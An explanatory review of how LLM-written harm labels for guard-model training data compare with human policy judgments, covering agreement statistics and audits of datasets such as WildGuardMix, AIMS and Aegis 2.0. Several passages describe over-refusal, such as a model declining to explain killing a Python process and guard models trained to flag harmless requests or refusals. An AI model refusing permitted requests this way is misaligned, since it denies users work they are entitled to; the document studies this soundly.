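# Agreement Between LLM Harm Labels and Human Policy Judgments

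## What a harm label is and how agreement with a policy is measured

Companies that build products on large language models often add a guard model, a classifier that labels user requests or the main model's answers as harmful or harmless. Developers train it on labelled examples, often tens of thousands. Paying people to write and label that many is slow and expensive, so developers now use other language models for much of the work.

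A harm label records a judgment that a prompt, a response or a post is harmful or safe, sometimes with a category such as fraud or hate speech, or a grade of severity. In principle the judgment follows from a written policy, which defines harmful content through categories, exceptions and examples. But the developers of a labelling model (a language model that assigns harm labels) have already trained it to treat some content as harmful, and it may keep applying this implicit concept of harm whatever policy it receives. A guard model trained on these labels would then learn to enforce rules that the company didn't write. To find out whether this happens, researchers compare the model's labels with human labels for the same items and count the matches. They have to interpret the count carefully, because labels can describe different things and the people may have worked from the policy or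 from their own opinions.

### How a training set comes about

Harm labelling starts with a policy, and two organisations can reasonably write opposite ones. *Granite.Trust Policy Tools* (Baracaldo, Mello and colleagues, 2026) presents IBM's format for writing policies, which lists what a response cannot contain and what it may contain for each risk. Its running example is an assistant for tourists. For places where adults may drink, the sample policy on minors and beer forbids explaining ways around age checks but allows stating the legal drinking age and facts about alcohol and the developing body. For places that prohibit alcohol, the sample policy forbids any information about alcoholic drinks, including recipes. Telling an adult tourist where to find a brewery would therefore violate the second policy but not the first.

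*BARRED* (Mazza and Levi, 2026) describes a method that fixes an example's label before a model writes the text. A program randomly chooses whether the example should break a rule or comply with it, picks a feature of the task to vary, and asks a model for a borderline case that fits. This intended label records what the program requested, before anyone has checked whether the text matches it.

Baracaldo and colleagues warn that a model told only to produce "unsafe" examples writes text that reflects its own alignment rather than the target policy. Much of that text is benign, and training a guard model on it leads to over-refusal because the guard model learns to treat harmless requests as harmful. For some risks, the open-source models they tried could hardly produce any malicious examples. An earlier version of their pipeline, which did not consult the policy, kept generating safe examples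 in those cases without any warning.

Most pipelines therefore add a check, usually by another model. They differ in how they handle a result that contradicts the intended label. Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 relabel the generated responses for *WildGuard*, an open guard model, and moved mismatched items into a different category. Mazza and Levi keep the label and change the text. In their method, one model argues for the intended label throughout, while a panel of judge models evaluates the case over several rounds. If the judges do not all accept the label, the generating model rewrites the example to address their objections, and the program discards it after a set number of failures. The pipeline in *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training* (2025) drops an item when a confident consensus among several voting models contradicts its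 existing label.

Some pipelines use labels from judge models as the final labels. In *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models*, Nandwana, Lim and colleagues (2025) at the gaming platform Roblox gave a model the platform's policy document and had it write adversarial prompts, which hide their purpose from a model or classifier. Three other models answered the prompts, and judge models labelled each pair of prompt and response.

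In all these designs a model's judgment determines the label, so a bias shared by the models would go unnoticed. Dropping contested items can also remove the exceptions the guard model most needs to learn. For example, if the voting models are all stricter than the policy about frank talk of drugs, they will vote down items that the policy allows, and the guard model will never be trained on them.

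People check the labels at the end, usually by reviewing a sample. Rao and colleagues, for instance, had annotators relabel 500 items to audit GPT-4's labels for a training set of almost 87,000 items.

### Prompt harm, response harm and refusal

A label can record whether the user asks for something harmful (prompt harm), whether the answer contains or assists something harmful (response harm), or whether the model declined (refusal). Rao and colleagues explain the need for a refusal label with the example of a user who asks how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a computer program. A model might mistake this for a question about violence and decline. The response-harm label would be "safe" whether the model declined or answered, so only the refusal label would show the mistake.

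A prompt's harm label often differs from the label of the response it gets. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) gave 6,000 prompts to seven open-weight models and compared each prompt's label in its source dataset with a judge model's label for each response. The two labels matched on 50.5% of nearly 42,000 pairs, barely above chance. About 53% of the prompts were labeled malicious, but only 3.7% of the responses were harmful, mostly because the models answered malicious prompts safely. Part of the gap arose because two of the four source datasets used "malicious" to mean a prompt injection, an attempt to override a model's instructions, which need not ask for anything harmful.

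Even a response label depends on how much of the exchange the labeller reads. Vidgen, Scherrer and colleagues (2023) note in *SIMPLESAFETYTESTS* that a safety filter can assess the prompt alone, the response alone, or the response in light of the prompt. They prefer the last because a response such as "Yes, you should" can't be judged without knowing the question. If the model and the human annotators read different amounts of the exchange, some of their disagreement comes from that difference rather than from how they judge harm.

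### Who supplies the reference label

The reference label is the human judgment against which researchers check a model's label. It can come from people whose training and expertise differ widely. Crowd workers are members of the public who are recruited online and usually get brief instructions. Trained annotators have practised on the task and its guidelines. The three who labelled 3,000 responses for Vidgen and colleagues had training in recognising unsafe content, and the team revised the guidelines over several rounds of testing to settle edge cases. Policy experts know the policy professionally, often because they help to write or enforce it. Nandwana and colleagues had three experts label each item in the Roblox test set and kept a label only if at least two agreed.

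Good instructions do not make human annotators' labels an expert reference. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared people and models on political science texts using a common coding framework, and it explicitly states that its results do not show how models compare with trained expert coders.

The annotators' task matters at least as much as who they are. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguish prescriptive annotation, in which annotators apply one belief that the guidelines spell out, from descriptive annotation, in which they record their own views. Descriptive labels work like survey responses and can show how acceptable users would find a moderation decision, or how views differ between groups. A platform needs prescriptive labels to enforce its own content rules.

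To show the contrast, the team split 60 annotators into three groups of 20 and had each group label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The first group said whether they personally felt each post was hateful. The second used detailed guidelines to decide whether each post met the criteria for hate speech. The third, a control group, answered the same question as the second but had only a short definition.

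| Instructions | Average raw agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Personal opinion | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Criteria with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Criteria with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Kappa is agreement corrected for chance, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level; the formulas are below. Members of the control group were told to apply a criterion, yet they agreed with each other no more than people giving opinions did, and the two groups did not differ systematically in which posts they disagreed about. So a study that gives its annotators a one-sentence definition of harm has probably collected their opinions, even if that was not the aim. The experiment covers only one topic and 200 posts, but the gap is very wide.

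Human labels can test whether a model follows a policy only if the annotators applied that policy. For example, a policy might allow news reports to quote a slur. If the annotators gave their personal views instead and most found such a report hateful, a model that flagged it would match the reference label but contradict the policy, and a model that followed the policy would be scored as wrong. Disagreement among annotators giving opinions may reflect a real difference in belief, but when annotators are applying guidelines, it means that someone misapplied them or that they were inadequate. Röttger and colleagues concede that no guidelines cover every case, so annotators still fill the gaps with their own judgment.

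### A worked example

Suppose human annotators, applying a policy, call 50 of 1,000 items harmful. The labelling model flags 80, and 35 of its flags match theirs.

| | Human label: harmful | Human label: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model label: harmful | 35 | 45 | 80 |
| Model label: safe | 15 | 905 | 920 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Raw agreement is the share of items on which the two labels match, here (35 + 905) / 1,000, or 94%. A model that never flags anything would score higher, at 95%, because it would agree with the annotators on all 950 safe items.

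Cohen's kappa tries to remove the agreement that two raters would reach by luck. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement measures in language research, gives the formula as

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

where Pₒ is the raw agreement and Pₑ the agreement to expect by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. The humans call 5% of items harmful and the model 8%. If the two labelled independently at those rates, they would both say "harmful" on 0.05 × 0.08 = 0.4% of items and both say "safe" on 0.95 × 0.92 = 87.4%, so Pₑ is 0.878. Kappa is then (0.94 − 0.878) / (1 − 0.878), or about 0.51. The model has achieved roughly half of the agreement that chance left open. The model that never flags gets exactly 0.

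The prevalence- and bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK) replaces the chance term with 0.5, which reduces the formula to 2Pₒ − 1. Here it gives 0.88. PABAK only rescales raw agreement, so it has the same weakness. The model that never flags anything scores 0.90, higher than the model that finds most of the harmful items.

None of these figures separates over-flagging from under-flagging, which requires two rates with different denominators. The over-flagging rate is the share of items with a safe reference label that the model calls harmful, here 45 of 950, or 4.7%. The under-flagging rate is the share of items with a harmful reference label that the model calls safe, here 15 of 50, or 30%, even though raw agreement is 94%. Some studies instead report the share of flags that are wrong, which divides the same 45 over-flagged items by all 80 flagged items and gives 56%.

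Most of these numbers change with the make-up of the sample, even when the model's behaviour stays the same. In the table below, the two error rates are fixed and only the harmful share of the sample changes.

| Harmful share of sample | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa | PABAK | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 0.21 | 0.90 | 87% |
| 5% | 94% | 0.51 | 0.88 | 56% |
| 50% | 83% | 0.65 | 0.65 | 6% |

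From the 5% sample to the balanced one, raw agreement falls by 11 points while kappa rises from 0.51 to 0.65. A reader who saw only one of those columns would conclude that the model had got worse or better, depending on the column. The 1% row is realistic, since Krause and Chang (2025), in *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*, report that fewer than 1% of the advertisements in Google's production traffic are clickbait. Test sets for guard models often contain a large share of harmful items by design, so a model's kappa will tend to be higher on them than on live traffic.

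Real data show the same effect. In *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026), two veterinary examiners graded the left eyes of 60 dogs as fit or unfit for breeding. They agreed on 53, or 88%, but kappa was 0.18 because nearly all the eyes were fit. Rebalancing the data without changing the seven disagreements raised kappa to 0.77. In four of the text-coding studies in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, fewer than 14% of labels were positive. Human coders in those studies agreed on more than 85% of texts, but a chance-corrected score stayed below 0.45.

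Studies also need to report the direction of the errors separately, because raw agreement, kappa and PABAK all treat the two raters as interchangeable. If the roles in the example were exchanged, so that the humans called 80 items harmful and the model flagged 50, with the same 35 in common, all three statistics would stay the same. But the under-flagging rate would rise to 45 of 80, or 56%, and the over-flagging rate would fall to 15 of 920, or 1.6%, making the model lax rather than cautious. A single agreement figure therefore can't be interpreted without the harmful share of the sample and the two error rates.

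An error rate can be imprecise even when the total sample is large. The under-flagging rate in the example is calculated from only 50 of the 1,000 items, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 19% to 44%.

### More raters and finer grades

Cohen's kappa compares two raters. Fleiss' kappa handles three or more by averaging, over all items, the share of rater pairs that agree. The overall proportion of each label determines the agreement expected by chance. All three annotators agreed on 2,750 of the 3,000 responses that Vidgen and colleagues collected, and one pair in three agreed on each of the other 250, so pairwise agreement averages 94.4%. About a fifth of the responses were unsafe, which puts chance agreement near 0.68 and kappa near 0.83, the value Vidgen and colleagues report. Rao and colleagues, also with three annotators per item, found lower kappas on their test set, with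 more agreement on whether the model refused (0.72) than on whether the prompt (0.55) or the response (0.50) was harmful.

Severity grades need weighted kappa because plain kappa treats a disagreement between "mild" and "severe" the same as one between "none" and "severe". Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses, in both the observed and the expected agreement. *Inter-rater reliability of the QuIS*, a study of observers who rated how hospital staff treated patients, sets out the method for a five-point scale. With three grades and linear weights, a one-step disagreement gets half credit and a two-step disagreement gets none. Quadratic weights penalize large disagreements more heavily relative to small ones. A weighted kappa is not comparable with an unweighted one, or with one that uses different weights.

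Studies in this literature also use Krippendorff's alpha, which is calculated from disagreements instead of agreements and can handle missing labels, and Gwet's AC1, whose chance term is less sensitive to lopsided samples. Neither establishes what chance agreement really is because, as *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) points out, nobody observes the chance term independently of the data. It follows from an assumption about how raters would distribute their labels if they had nothing in common. Switching between kappa and AC1 changes that assumption and therefore the quantity being measured. Kowalska and colleagues call the cut-offs in the familiar verbal scales, on which 0.51 counts as "moderate", somewhat arbitrary.

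### Agreement between people as a benchmark

People who apply the same policy to the same items sometimes disagree, so it would be odd to fault a model for disagreeing with one annotator as often as another annotator does. Researchers therefore measure agreement between humans and compare the model against it. Krause and Chang treat agreement among policy experts as the ceiling for model performance. On their tasks, experts agreed with each other at a kappa of about 0.8, while crowd workers agreed with experts at 0.41 to 0.59. James, summarising earlier work, advises against treating human agreement as a hard limit. A model can match a well-settled majority label more often than a single tired annotator does.

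Mishra and colleagues had two people check the judge model's labels on 1,050 prompt-response pairs. The first annotator labeled 161 pairs harmful, the second 103 and the judge 163. The first three columns below come from their paper, and the error rates are calculated using these totals.

| Comparison | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa | PABAK | Judge's over-flagging | Judge's under-flagging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
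| Annotator 1 and annotator 2 | 92.6% | 0.66 | 0.85 | – | – |
| Judge and annotator 1 | 95.4% | 0.83 | 0.91 | 2.8% | 14% |
| Judge and annotator 2 | 92.6% | 0.67 | 0.85 | 7.3% | 9% |

The judge agrees with each person at least as well as the two people agree with each other, so it meets the standard of human agreement. But the first person flagged pairs more readily, marking 68 as harmful that the second did not, while the reverse happened only 10 times. Whether the judge flags too much depends on which person read the guidelines correctly, and this cannot be determined from agreement statistics. The kappas also do not carry over to the whole corpus, because they depend on the share of harmful pairs, which by the judge's own labels was about 16% in the audit and 3.7% in the corpus.

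Statisticians treat the two questions separately. Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014), in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, use "reliability" for agreement between raters and "validity" for agreement with a gold standard. Raters can therefore agree with one another and all be wrong. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) found that three model judges that scored legal reasoning agreed with one another far more than three human annotators did, but the models' shared scoring pattern differed from the human scores. Human annotators from one country, or from one training session with a mistaken instructor, may likewise all overlook the same exception in a policy and still produce a high kappa.

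A stronger check is to have someone who knows the policy reread items against its text, including items on which everyone agreed. Few reference sets are checked this fully. Rao and colleagues labeled their test set by majority vote of three annotators, ran GPT-4 on the same items, and inspected by hand those where GPT-4 disagreed with the majority. This catches mistakes that only the annotators made, but mistakes that GPT-4 also made were never inspected and stayed in the reference set.

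## Checks of model-written labels in guard training sets

Developers who release a training set with model-written labels usually publish a small check of those labels. People label or review a sample, and the paper reports how often they agreed with the model. Agreement ranges from about 72% to 100%. Much of that variation comes from how the developers picked the sample and what the checkers could see, rather than from the labelling models.

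### How GPT-4 labelled WildGuardMix

In 2024, Rao and colleagues published an unusually well-documented check of the labels in WildGuardMix, the dataset used to train their guard model, WildGuard. Newer models have long surpassed the version of GPT-4 that produced most of its labels, but researchers in 2026 still train guard models on the dataset and test them on its human-labelled test set.

The 86,759 training items come from four sources:

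| Source | Items | Origin of the prompt's harm label |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic prompts, direct and adversarial, about half with responses | 71,879 | Intended label, then GPT-4 |
| Difficult refusals and compliant answers written by GPT-4 | 3,501 | Intended label |
| Real user prompts from two public chat logs | 1,888 | OpenAI's Moderation API, an automatic filter |
| Prompts from older safety datasets written by people | 9,491 | GPT-4 |

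GPT-4 wrote the harmful synthetic prompts from a risk category, its definition and a narrow topic, with instructions to produce "requests that should be refused by a language model". It also wrote harmless prompts that either only sound dangerous, such as asking how to smash a ball in tennis, or deal with a sensitive subject safely. A second program disguised some prompts of both kinds with tactics from real attempts to get around safety rules. Other models then wrote a refusal and a compliant answer to many of the prompts, and GPT-4 labelled the exchanges.

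Rao and colleagues gave GPT-4 no definition of harm. They asked it whether an assistant should respond to the request "according to reasonable AI assistant policies", so the boundary between harmful and harmless requests depended on GPT-4's implicit concept of harm. They tried adding guidelines to the question but kept the short version because it performed best across their evaluations.

The crowd workers who relabelled the 500 audited items had first passed a screening test by agreeing with the researchers on at least 80% of items. Unlike GPT-4, they had a written definition of harm, which covered hateful or explicit language, malicious uses, misinformation, privacy, and anything else they judged harmful by common sense.

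The table compares GPT-4's agreement with the workers' majority vote to the workers' agreement with each other on WildGuardMix's test set. The intervals assume a random sample. The paper gives only kappas for the workers, so their raw agreement is an estimate based on those kappas and the share of each label.

| Label | GPT-4 and the crowd vote | 95% interval | Two crowd workers (estimated) | Fleiss' kappa between workers |
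|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt harm | 92% | 89–94% | 78% | 0.55 |
| Response harm | 82% | 78–85% | 86% | 0.50 |
| Refusal | 95% | 93–97% | 88% | 0.72 |

A vote of three people is steadier than one person's label, so a competent labeller should match the vote more often than two workers match each other. GPT-4 does so on prompt harm and refusal but not on response harm. The two samples contain different items, so the comparison is rough. If the audited sample is representative of the 35,642 synthetic exchanges in the training set, a crowd vote would overturn about 6,400 of their response-harm labels. Rao and colleagues nevertheless concluded that the audit confirmed the labels' high quality. They reported only agreement, so readers can't tell whether GPT-4 labelled more or fewer responses harmful than the crowd did.

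The audit also left out the three smaller sources, which supply 17% of the training set, because the team considered checks there unnecessary. The labels on the real user prompts look the least reliable. In the paper's own benchmarks, the Moderation API scored an F1 of 9.6 out of 100 on HarmBench, a set of 239 harmful prompts. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of flags that are correct and the share of harmful items that the classifier catches. Every flag is correct on an all-harmful set, so this score means that the API caught about 5% of the prompts. So some of the 944 user prompts that it passed as harmless are probably harmful, although the 944 make up only 1% of the training data.

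### Rechecking only where GPT-4 disagreed

The recheck of WildGuardMix's test set favours GPT-4 because it covered only the items on which GPT-4 disagreed with the crowd's vote.

Suppose the crowd vote is wrong on 100 of 1,000 prompts and GPT-4 is wrong on 80, with both wrong on 30. Because there are only two possible labels, the crowd and GPT-4 agree on those 30. They disagree on the other 70 crowd errors and the other 50 GPT-4 errors, so raw agreement is 88%. If researchers inspect only these 120 disagreements and correct the crowd's 70 errors, the 30 shared errors remain in the labels. GPT-4 then differs from the corrected labels on only 50 prompts and scores 95%, although its true accuracy is 92%.

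A rival model that also makes 80 mistakes, but correctly labels the 30 items with shared errors, would have those 30 answers marked wrong and score 89%. The corrected labels therefore favour GPT-4 and any guard model that has learned its mistakes, which may include WildGuard. On prompt harm, Rao and colleagues report an F1 of 88.9 for WildGuard, 87.9 for GPT-4 and 70.9 for Llama Guard 2, Meta's guard model. The recheck is unlikely to explain the 18-point gap between WildGuard and Llama Guard 2, but it could easily affect small differences between a GPT-4-trained model and a close competitor.

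The researchers could have measured the shared errors by also inspecting a random sample of items where GPT-4 and the crowd agreed. The 500-item audit compared GPT-4 with the crowd's vote, so its figures should not have this bias.

### Relabelling the prompts that classifiers find hard

In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) had people relabel 1,275 of the most uncertain prompts in WildGuardMix. They called the relabeled set AIMS (Annotated Intents for Model Safety).

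To find the prompts, they trained three small classifiers on a tenth of WildGuardMix's English training data and ran them on the rest. They kept prompts with an average predicted probability of harm between 0.35 and 0.65. Because the classifiers had learned from WildGuardMix's own labels, a prompt could fall in this range either because it was borderline or because the dataset labels similar prompts inconsistently. In both cases, its label is more likely than usual to be wrong. About 70% of the selected prompts were adversarial.

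Six university students did the labelling as part of their coursework. All had a bachelor's degree and some training in language processing, and they practised on 30 shared prompts first. They used WildGuard's harm categories but saw neither the original label nor each other's answers. For each prompt, they wrote one sentence about what the user wanted, then graded the request on a four-point scale from completely safe to completely harmful. The team later reduced these grades to two labels. The median time per label was 57 seconds.

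The students' labels matched the original ones on 72.5% of prompts. Labels changed from safe to harmful on 15.2% of prompts (about 194) and from harmful to safe on 12.3% (about 157). Chance alone would produce a difference this large roughly one time in twenty, so the original labels had no clear overall bias towards over-flagging or under-flagging.

The students relabelled 18.7% of adversarial prompts from safe to harmful, compared with 7.0% of the other prompts. Ferrao and colleagues suggest that a disguise hides harmful intent from automated labellers more than from people. This is plausible, but the students also had instructions to describe the goal behind any disguise, and GPT-4 had no similar instruction. A labelling model with the same instruction might have caught some of these prompts.

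The students' labels are not a reliable reference either. For 1,050 of the 1,275 prompts, the dataset has only one student label. On the 225 prompts that several students labelled, their kappa was 0.55, which corresponds to raw agreement of about 78% if roughly half the labels were "harmful". By that estimate, the original label matched a student's label only about five percentage points less often than a second student's would have. Some of the students' labels are also debatable. One student marked a request for an insult about a hairy back as completely harmful, which would be right under a strict anti-bullying policy but wrong under one that allows crude jokes.

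### Whether the human labels trained a better guard model

Ferrao and colleagues tested the new human labels by training on them. A large teacher model received each prompt with its label and wrote a justification, and a smaller student model learned to produce the label and the justification. The team varied the labels and kept the prompts, models and training procedure fixed. The student model's mean F1 on held-out benchmarks was 0.800 with the original labels, 0.811 with the human labels, and 0.822 with the human labels plus the annotators' sentences about intent.

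A gain of 0.011 is hard to distinguish from noise. The team reports only one score for each set of labels in this comparison, and its 95% intervals for two other models on the same kind of evaluation extend about 0.011 or 0.012 on each side of the score. The result is weak evidence that the human labels are better.

Gemma-3-12B, the student model behind the 0.822 result, scored 0.802 before training. Training on the original labels therefore did not improve its average score on these difficult prompts. Training on the human labels improved it slightly, even though those labels differed from the originals on more than a quarter of the prompts.

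### Why 92% and 72.5% can both be right

The two figures describe different parts of the same dataset. AIMS covers about 2% of the distinct prompts in WildGuardMix's training set. A random audit of 500 items would include about ten prompts from that group, and at AIMS's disagreement rate the checkers would reject the original label on about three. If WildGuardMix adopted all the students' corrections, about half a percent of its prompt labels would change.

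The reference labels differ as well. Rao and colleagues compared GPT-4 with a vote of three crowd workers, which cancels out some individual mistakes. Ferrao and colleagues mostly compared the original label with one student's judgment, so every mistake by the student counts as a disagreement. Some of the original labels in AIMS may also not come from GPT-4.

The 92% figure is therefore a reasonable estimate for typical synthetic prompts, many of which are either blunt requests for something harmful or plainly innocent. For prompts near the boundary, 72.5% is a reasonable estimate. The lower figure matters more to a developer who wants a guard model to follow a particular policy, because even a mediocre labeller gets the obvious prompts right, and the model learns where the boundary lies from the borderline ones.

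### A judge compared with two people

Mishra and colleagues got a more favourable result in their audit. Their judge, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, agreed with one of the two human annotators more often than the annotators agreed with each other, and all three gave the same label to 948 of the 1,050 pairs. Based on this evidence, the team used the judge to label almost 42,000 pairs, including those they later used to train and test guard models.

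Agreement looks weaker among the 163 pairs that the judge labeled harmful. One annotator considered 25 of them safe (15%), and the other considered 69 safe (42%). The error rate of the judge's harmful labels therefore depends on which annotator read the guidelines correctly.

The audit also contained 163 flagged pairs, while a simple random sample of the same size would have contained about 38. The team took 150 pairs from each of seven models, and the selection must have over-represented harmful-looking exchanges, so the audit's error rates don't apply to the whole corpus. The judge flagged 7.3% of the audit pairs that the second annotator labeled safe. At that rate, it would have wrongly flagged about twice as many pairs across the corpus as it actually flagged in total.

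Mishra and colleagues list their reliance on one judge as a limitation because that judge also labelled the test pairs. Their best guard model's F1 of 0.807 on those pairs therefore measures how well it reproduces the judge's labels. If the judge misapplied the guidelines to some type of response, a guard model that learned the same mistake would score higher than one that applied them correctly.

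### A panel selected for its resemblance to WildGuard

NVIDIA's Aegis 2.0 dataset starts with human labels and uses models to fill a gap in them. Twelve trained annotators labelled the dialogues, with at least three labels for each and about 74% agreement (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025, *AEGIS2.0*). They labelled each exchange as a whole, not the prompt and the response separately, so they might mark an exchange as unsafe even when the model had properly declined a harmful request.

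The team used the annotators' majority vote as the prompt's label. If the vote was "safe", the response also received a safe label. If the vote was "unsafe", three open models read the response and voted on whether it was harmful. The models could therefore change a response's label from harmful to safe but not the reverse, so a harmful response kept its safe label if the annotators had voted the exchange safe.

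Ghosh and colleagues chose the models and their instructions according to how closely the resulting labels correlated with WildGuard's. They say licensing restrictions stopped them from using WildGuard itself. WildGuard was trained largely on labels that GPT-4 assigned or checked, so GPT-4's concept of response harm could influence Aegis 2.0 even though GPT-4 labeled none of its responses. Response harm was the task on which GPT-4's labels agreed least with the crowd's in the 500-item audit.

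The panel's labels clearly helped in training. When Ghosh and colleagues replaced them with the labels for whole exchanges, the guard model's F1 on responses fell from 0.753 to 0.511 on WildGuard's test set and from 0.789 to 0.521 on a second test set. Rao and colleagues had built the second set from answers to XSTest, a collection of prompts that includes harmless questions with alarming words. The labels for whole exchanges had probably taught the guard to flag refusals. People supplied the reference labels in both test sets, so the improvement doesn't just reflect agreement between models. But both sets come from WildGuard's developers, so they are poorly suited to finding mistakes that the panel inherited from WildGuard.

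One check for such inheritance is WildGuard's performance on Aegis 2.0's own test set. Its F1 is 5 points higher than Llama Guard 2's on prompts, which people labelled, and 16 points higher on responses, where the panel decided many labels. The lead on responses would be larger if the panel reproduced WildGuard's judgments, but most of it probably has another cause, because WildGuard also leads Llama Guard 2 by 13 points on the responses in BeaverTails, which people labelled by hand.

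### Reviewers who saw the label first

Agreement was highest in the smallest check. Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Guardian-as-an-Advisor*, built GuardSet by merging more than 55 public datasets into about 208,000 items. They converted the original labels into a common scheme and had DeepSeek-R1 write an explanation for each label. GPT-4o-mini then discarded items whose label and explanation did not match. Finally, a doctoral student and an undergraduate in computer science reviewed 128 items. One approved all of them and the other approved 127.

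The reviewers had to judge whether each label was correct and whether the explanation was consistent with it. The second judgment required seeing both, so the review was not blind. The reviewers approved or rejected an answer that came with an argument for it, whereas the AIMS students had to reach an answer themselves. A reviewer who would have hesitated over a borderline prompt on their own may accept a label that sounds reasonable.

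Many of the items were probably also easy to label. According to the paper's list of sources, about 41% of the training set is ordinary questions and instructions, including school science, mathematics, programming and trivia. A random sample of 128 would contain about 52 of these, few of which anyone would call harmful. Agreement on such items reveals little about how people would label harder ones, such as a novelist's question about poisons.

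Even if every approval was correct, 128 items are too few to rule out many errors. With no mistakes in a random sample of that size, the true error rate could still be as high as 2.3% at 95% confidence, or about 4,800 wrong labels in a dataset as large as GuardSet. Huang and colleagues describe their validation as small-scale, and it is best at catching gross failures, such as a source whose labels they had accidentally reversed.

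### Rare categories and policies that nobody applied

A random audit can estimate the average quality of labels in the mix it was drawn from, but it gives little information about small categories. Cyberattack requests make up about 2% of the synthetic items in WildGuardMix's training set, so a random sample of 500 would contain about 11. If GPT-4 had mislabelled three of them, the error rate for that category could lie between 10% and 57%, while overall agreement would fall by only 0.6 points. Measuring an error rate of around 20% to within five points takes about 250 items. Doing this for each of WildGuardMix's 13 harm subcategories would take more than 3,000 items, over six times the size of the audit.

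Some of the most serious harms are even rarer in the training data. Ghosh and colleagues grouped WildGuardMix by topic and found that suicide, self-harm and child sexual abuse were underrepresented. GuardSet takes only about 1,000 training items from ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written and often implicit hate speech. A random sample of 128 GuardSet training items has roughly an even chance of containing none from ToxiGen.

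For *Granite Guardian* (Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2024), IBM had three people label each of 7,000 prompt-response pairs. Their agreement on prompts ranged from 0.73 for attempts to manipulate the model to 0.89 for unethical behaviour. IBM then trained an early guard model and had people label 1,000 more examples on which the model's scores for "safe" and "unsafe" were closest.

This puts human effort where model-written labels are likely to be weakest, but developers can't estimate average label quality from a sample chosen for its difficulty. They need a random sample for that, and a second, targeted sample for uncertain cases and rare categories. WildGuardMix has something close to both, but only because a different team relabelled part of it more than a year later.

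Checking more items would not help if the checkers applied the wrong policy. The crowd workers who audited WildGuardMix had instructions to flag explicit sexual content, and the AIMS students used the same categories. A publisher of adult fiction might have a policy that allows explicit scenes between adults. If GPT-4, the crowd workers and the students all labeled a request for such a scene as harmful, every check would count this as agreement, even though the label contradicts the publisher's policy. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that other developers may prefer different harm categories. Before training on the dataset, the publisher would need people to relabel a sample under its own policy and count how many labels changed.

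## Agreement by harm category, from explicit threats to subtle bias

A labelling model can agree well with humans overall and still do badly in one category. Studies that score categories separately tend to find the highest agreement on explicit text, such as insults, threats and refusals, and the lowest where a rater has to infer the harm. This gap was clear in models from 2024. It is less consistent in newer studies, and some of it may come from how rare a category is or how much the human annotators disagree.

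### Insults and microaggressions in 28 languages

*RTP-LX* (de Wynter, Watts and colleagues, May 2024) tested ten language models on toxic text in 28 languages. Newer models have replaced all ten, but the study remains a useful baseline. Professional translators translated 1,000 sentence openings from Reddit into each language, replacing American references with local ones. For most languages, the team added 50 to 100 prompts that could offend a native speaker but contained no profanity.

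Three professional annotators per language graded every prompt in eight categories. They used five grades for overall toxicity and three for the other seven categories (no harm, harm that depends on context, and explicit harm). The annotators' average weighted kappa with each other was 0.62, and GPT-4 Turbo, the closest model, came within 0.22 of that.

The models agreed most with the annotators on insults, violence and sexual content. They agreed least on microaggressions, bias and identity attacks. A microaggression is a remark that singles out a group without open hostility, such as asking someone "where are you really from?"

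Models often skipped the middle grade, either passing remarks that were harmful in context or grading them as explicit. They also gave harm grades to harmless sentence endings that the translators had written. Gemma 2B did this up to 40% of the time, while Llama Guard almost never did. Llama Guard had the highest raw agreement of the language models on the toxic prompts, but its kappa was second lowest because it gave nearly everything the same grade.

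### Three newer comparisons with people

In *IndicSafe*, Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026) found a much narrower spread. Their 500 prompts cover subjects such as caste, religion, health and politics, and native speakers translated them into 12 South Asian languages. GPT-4o labelled 60,000 responses from ten models as safe, unsafe, a refusal or ambiguous, and 18 bilingual annotators labelled 3,000 of these responses.

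GPT-4o's average kappa with the annotators was 0.64, close to the 0.67 among the annotators themselves. GPT-4o's agreement by category ranged from 0.71 for requests for harmful instructions to 0.56 for deliberately ambiguous prompts. The range by language was almost as wide, from 0.69 for Hindi to 0.57 for Nepali. De Wynter and colleagues also found weaker agreement in languages with less material online.

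Agreement was higher for hate speech (kappa 0.66) than for gender and caste discrimination (0.61), as the 2024 pattern would predict. But each category has only about 300 responses, so each kappa has a margin of error of roughly ±0.07. The order also reverses with linearly weighted kappa, which is 0.69 for discrimination and 0.62 for hate speech.

Some of the disagreements may come from overlapping labels rather than different judgments about harm. An appropriate refusal counts as safe under the guidelines, but refusals also have their own label, so two raters who both consider a response harmless can still label it differently.

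In a review of 400 responses, Pattnayak and Chowdhuri found that GPT-4o had labelled 33 unsafe responses safe and 15 harmless ones unsafe. They give the promotion of caste stereotypes as an example of the harms it missed. Across the whole collection, GPT-4o labelled about 19% of responses unsafe. If the same share held in the review, it would have flagged about 75 responses, about 60 of them correctly, and missed 33 of about 93 unsafe ones, an under-flagging rate of about 35%.

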